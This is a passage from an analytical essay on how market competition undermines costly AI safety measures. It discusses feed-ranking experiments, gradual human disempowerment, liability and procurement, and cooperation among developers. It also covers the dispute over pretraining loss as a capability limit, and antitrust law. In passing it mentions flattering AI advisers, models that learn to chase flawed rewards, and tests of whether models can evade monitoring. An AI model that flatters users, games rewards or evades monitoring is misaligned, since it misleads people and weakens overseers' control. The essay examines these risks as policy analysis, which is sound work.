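Other experiments found a lasting conflict between quality and usage. In 2020, *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and demoted posts that users were predicted to call bad. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

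In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The Facebook users spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the usual feed. They saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

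Tom Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in 2024 after a workshop with people from industry and universities. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding signs of quality and survey answers to the ranking can keep even more of them. This is good evidence that a defence can pay for itself. It may be somewhat too encouraging, because platforms are more likely to publish experiments in which doing good was also profitable.

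The main test of quality in the experiments was also whether it eventually raised usage. Under that rule, a platform improves quality only as far as doing so raises usage, as Facebook did with its weaker version. Users could also notice within a few months that their feed had improved, whereas even a year-long experiment might not detect the harm done by a flattering AI adviser.

### Gradual disempowerment

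Competition could also remove the people these defences rely on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because none of them can currently function without people. AI could remove that dependence even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked.

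A company that keeps strict human oversight has to compete with one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If companies replace most workers with AI, people will have less to spend, and production will depend less on what households want. GDP could still grow quickly, with a growing share of output serving other automated businesses.

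Harmful ideas have been limited by their own effects, because a community that followed a sufficiently destructive idea tended to fail, and the idea tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other could keep such an idea in circulation however much it harmed people. States have been similarly limited by their need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

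Fixing one of these systems can strain another. If AI ended most paid work, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. They would be safer from poverty but have less power to object if the government later cut the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support human work. Governments could also make democratic procedures faster, insist that laws and scientific results stay understandable, and give citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. Researchers could study how to align whole societies of people and machines, which nobody yet knows how to do.

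Kulveit and colleagues expect the restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction gives up, the more a company gains by getting around it. And if only some countries accept such restrictions, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least power. Christiano reaches the same conclusion about states that put on the brakes, but by a different argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

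One of their remedies is better metrics. They would track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Institutions could game these numbers like any others. For example, a company could have a manager sign every decision its AI makes, and a parliament could pass short, simple laws and leave the details to regulations drafted by machines.

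Such numbers may also be hard to interpret even if nobody games them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of AI use don't distinguish between uses that give people more power and uses that take it away. If everybody relies on AI to write code, they may have lost an important skill or may just be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing the people involved, which would add a qualitative audit to the metric.

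### Who would lose control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. He therefore thinks extreme inequality among people is more likely than humanity as a whole losing power.

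Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would lose control against their will. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful AI system whether they are heading for disaster. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and dealing with each other repeatedly makes cooperation easier. He guesses that losing control in this way after solving alignment is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of human power.

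These are strong objections to the claim that all people would lose power, but they do less to show that society would avoid drifting toward proxies. A few hundred owners could keep full legal control and still judge their AI systems by returns and approval ratings. They might never check whether those numbers still meant much.

Like Shulman, Davidson thinks people could use better AI to deal with gradual problems as they appear. This is plausible for falling wages, which everyone would notice, but less so for slow changes in what people want.

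Davidson's own attempt to improve the scenario comes close to the competition argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for sale. Customers increasingly prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Some people still insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer AI companies because they dislike the business, and those who do join it gradually adjust their beliefs to fit in. Truthful products lose in this version because customers don't want them, even when they are available. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

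In *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives a more general reason why such losses attract little attention. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans even when others act against it. The short-term gains from efficiency tend to be easy to count, while the long-term value of autonomy is hard to capture in economic analysis. For example, a city that closes its planning department and buys cheaper advice from an AI company can report the saving in next year's budget, but it has no comparable figure for the loss of everyone who could tell whether the advice was bad.

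Preserving autonomy may require less sacrifice than it seems, because some ways of doing it waste less than others. A country that wants to keep its factories can subsidize them directly, which usually wastes less than a tariff on all imports. Similarly, the city could keep six planners who regularly do the work without AI, instead of refusing to use AI at all.

All these accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its critique of gradual scenarios. If AI stopped improving, a company that kept people in charge would still be less efficient than its rivals, but the gap would stop widening, and customers would have time to find out what the cheaper product lacked.

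### Making everyone pay

If both companies in the first illustration had paid the 5%, they would still have equal sales after five years. Several arrangements aim to spread the cost across competitors.

Regulation is the most direct way to keep costly defences in use despite competition. Republic World reports that Amodei has called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Such a law removes the advantage of skipping a test, as long as inspectors can tell whether a company has run it properly. It works less well for defences that depend on judgement, such as human approval, because inspectors would mostly see signatures, which don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the decision.

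Companies also have an interest in what the rules leave out. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, was stronger than a rival bill in some places and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. Zvi thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

Liability makes companies pay for harm instead of telling them how to prevent it. Suppose a defence costs £2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a £100 million accident from 5% to 1%, preventing £4 million of expected harm a year. Adopting it saves money for a company that would have to compensate the victims, but without that liability the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

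However, to hold a company liable, a court needs a victim, a loss it can value and evidence of what caused the loss. These are easier to find after a factory explosion than after ten years of slightly worse advice to millions of people. Liability could even encourage companies to shift safety spending toward harms that lawyers can measure.

A large buyer can help by paying extra for a defence that the rest of the market doesn't yet value. In the mid-1980s, when few carmakers offered driver's airbags, the American government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with them. The order gave Ford guaranteed sales of a feature that most private buyers weren't asking for. A health service could similarly buy AI only from suppliers that let outside auditors read cases in full. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and suppliers would have a reason to develop the defence. This approach would probably need several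 large buyers, because a supplier can ignore a single hospital.

### Agreements between AI developers

Developers could also agree to pay the cost together. Each might prefer that everyone exercised caution, but prefer even more to race while the others held back. Suppose each developer gains 3 per quarter if all are cautious and 1 if all race, while one that secretly races alone gains 5. If the others discover this after *k* quarters and then race too, a developer does better to keep the agreement when

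δᵏ ≥ 0.5

where δ is how much it values a gain next quarter compared with the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the others would discover cheating within six quarters. If δ is 0.7, because a short lead might settle the whole race, they have to discover it within one quarter. Davidson is right that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but it also requires developers to see what their rivals are doing.

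At present, costly defences often can't survive competition. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

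On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI presented common standards as a way for developers to be careful without falling behind competitors.

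Such a limit needs a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *N* tokens, its logarithm is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have an *L* of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and on OpenAI's main test set, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A newer model started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits before they reach that range.

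Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that this measure, also known as pretraining loss, would not be enough. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI models, using a version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
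| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 get their advantage from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes from OpenAI's own graph that the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although the models are nearly three years apart.

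Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the yardstick. For instance, a company might leave some kinds of text out of training so that its model predicted the test set badly but worked just as well for customers. Even an honest company would have reason to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan pointed out that flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores. A limit meant to give people time to supervise AI could therefore increase the outcome-based training that makes supervision necessary.

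The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already listed several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing developers that use different data and perplexity's failure to capture gains from reasoning. He proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan would combine capability tests after training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and resident outside auditors. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Using so many measures would give developers more to dispute when deciding whether one of them had exceeded the limit.

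### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman thought companies could start without one and said he was open to ideas such as independent auditors.

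American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, even after watching a rival do so, and courts generally want evidence of an agreement, not just similar behaviour. When Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing AI, he endorsed an opinion but did not promise to delay a product. But a binding limit on how capable each company's models may be would be an agreement, and it would restrict what customers can buy.

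Good intentions may not be enough to justify an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price, supposedly because cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Agreements to use common testing methods or share information on security flaws are easier to defend because they restrain developers less, leaving each company to decide what to sell.

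Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than regulations required, even though they had the technology to do so. AI companies that met to discuss safety standards could similarly settle on a minimal standard and protect one another from any rival that wanted to offer more.

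A government can avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. It can also let outsiders examine the limit before it takes effect, which reduces the risk that the leading companies write it to suit themselves. Altman sees international coordination as the clearest case in which OpenAI would need government support. A country that limited only its own developers would free them from competing with each other on safety, but it would be in the position of Christiano's braking state unless other countries did the same.
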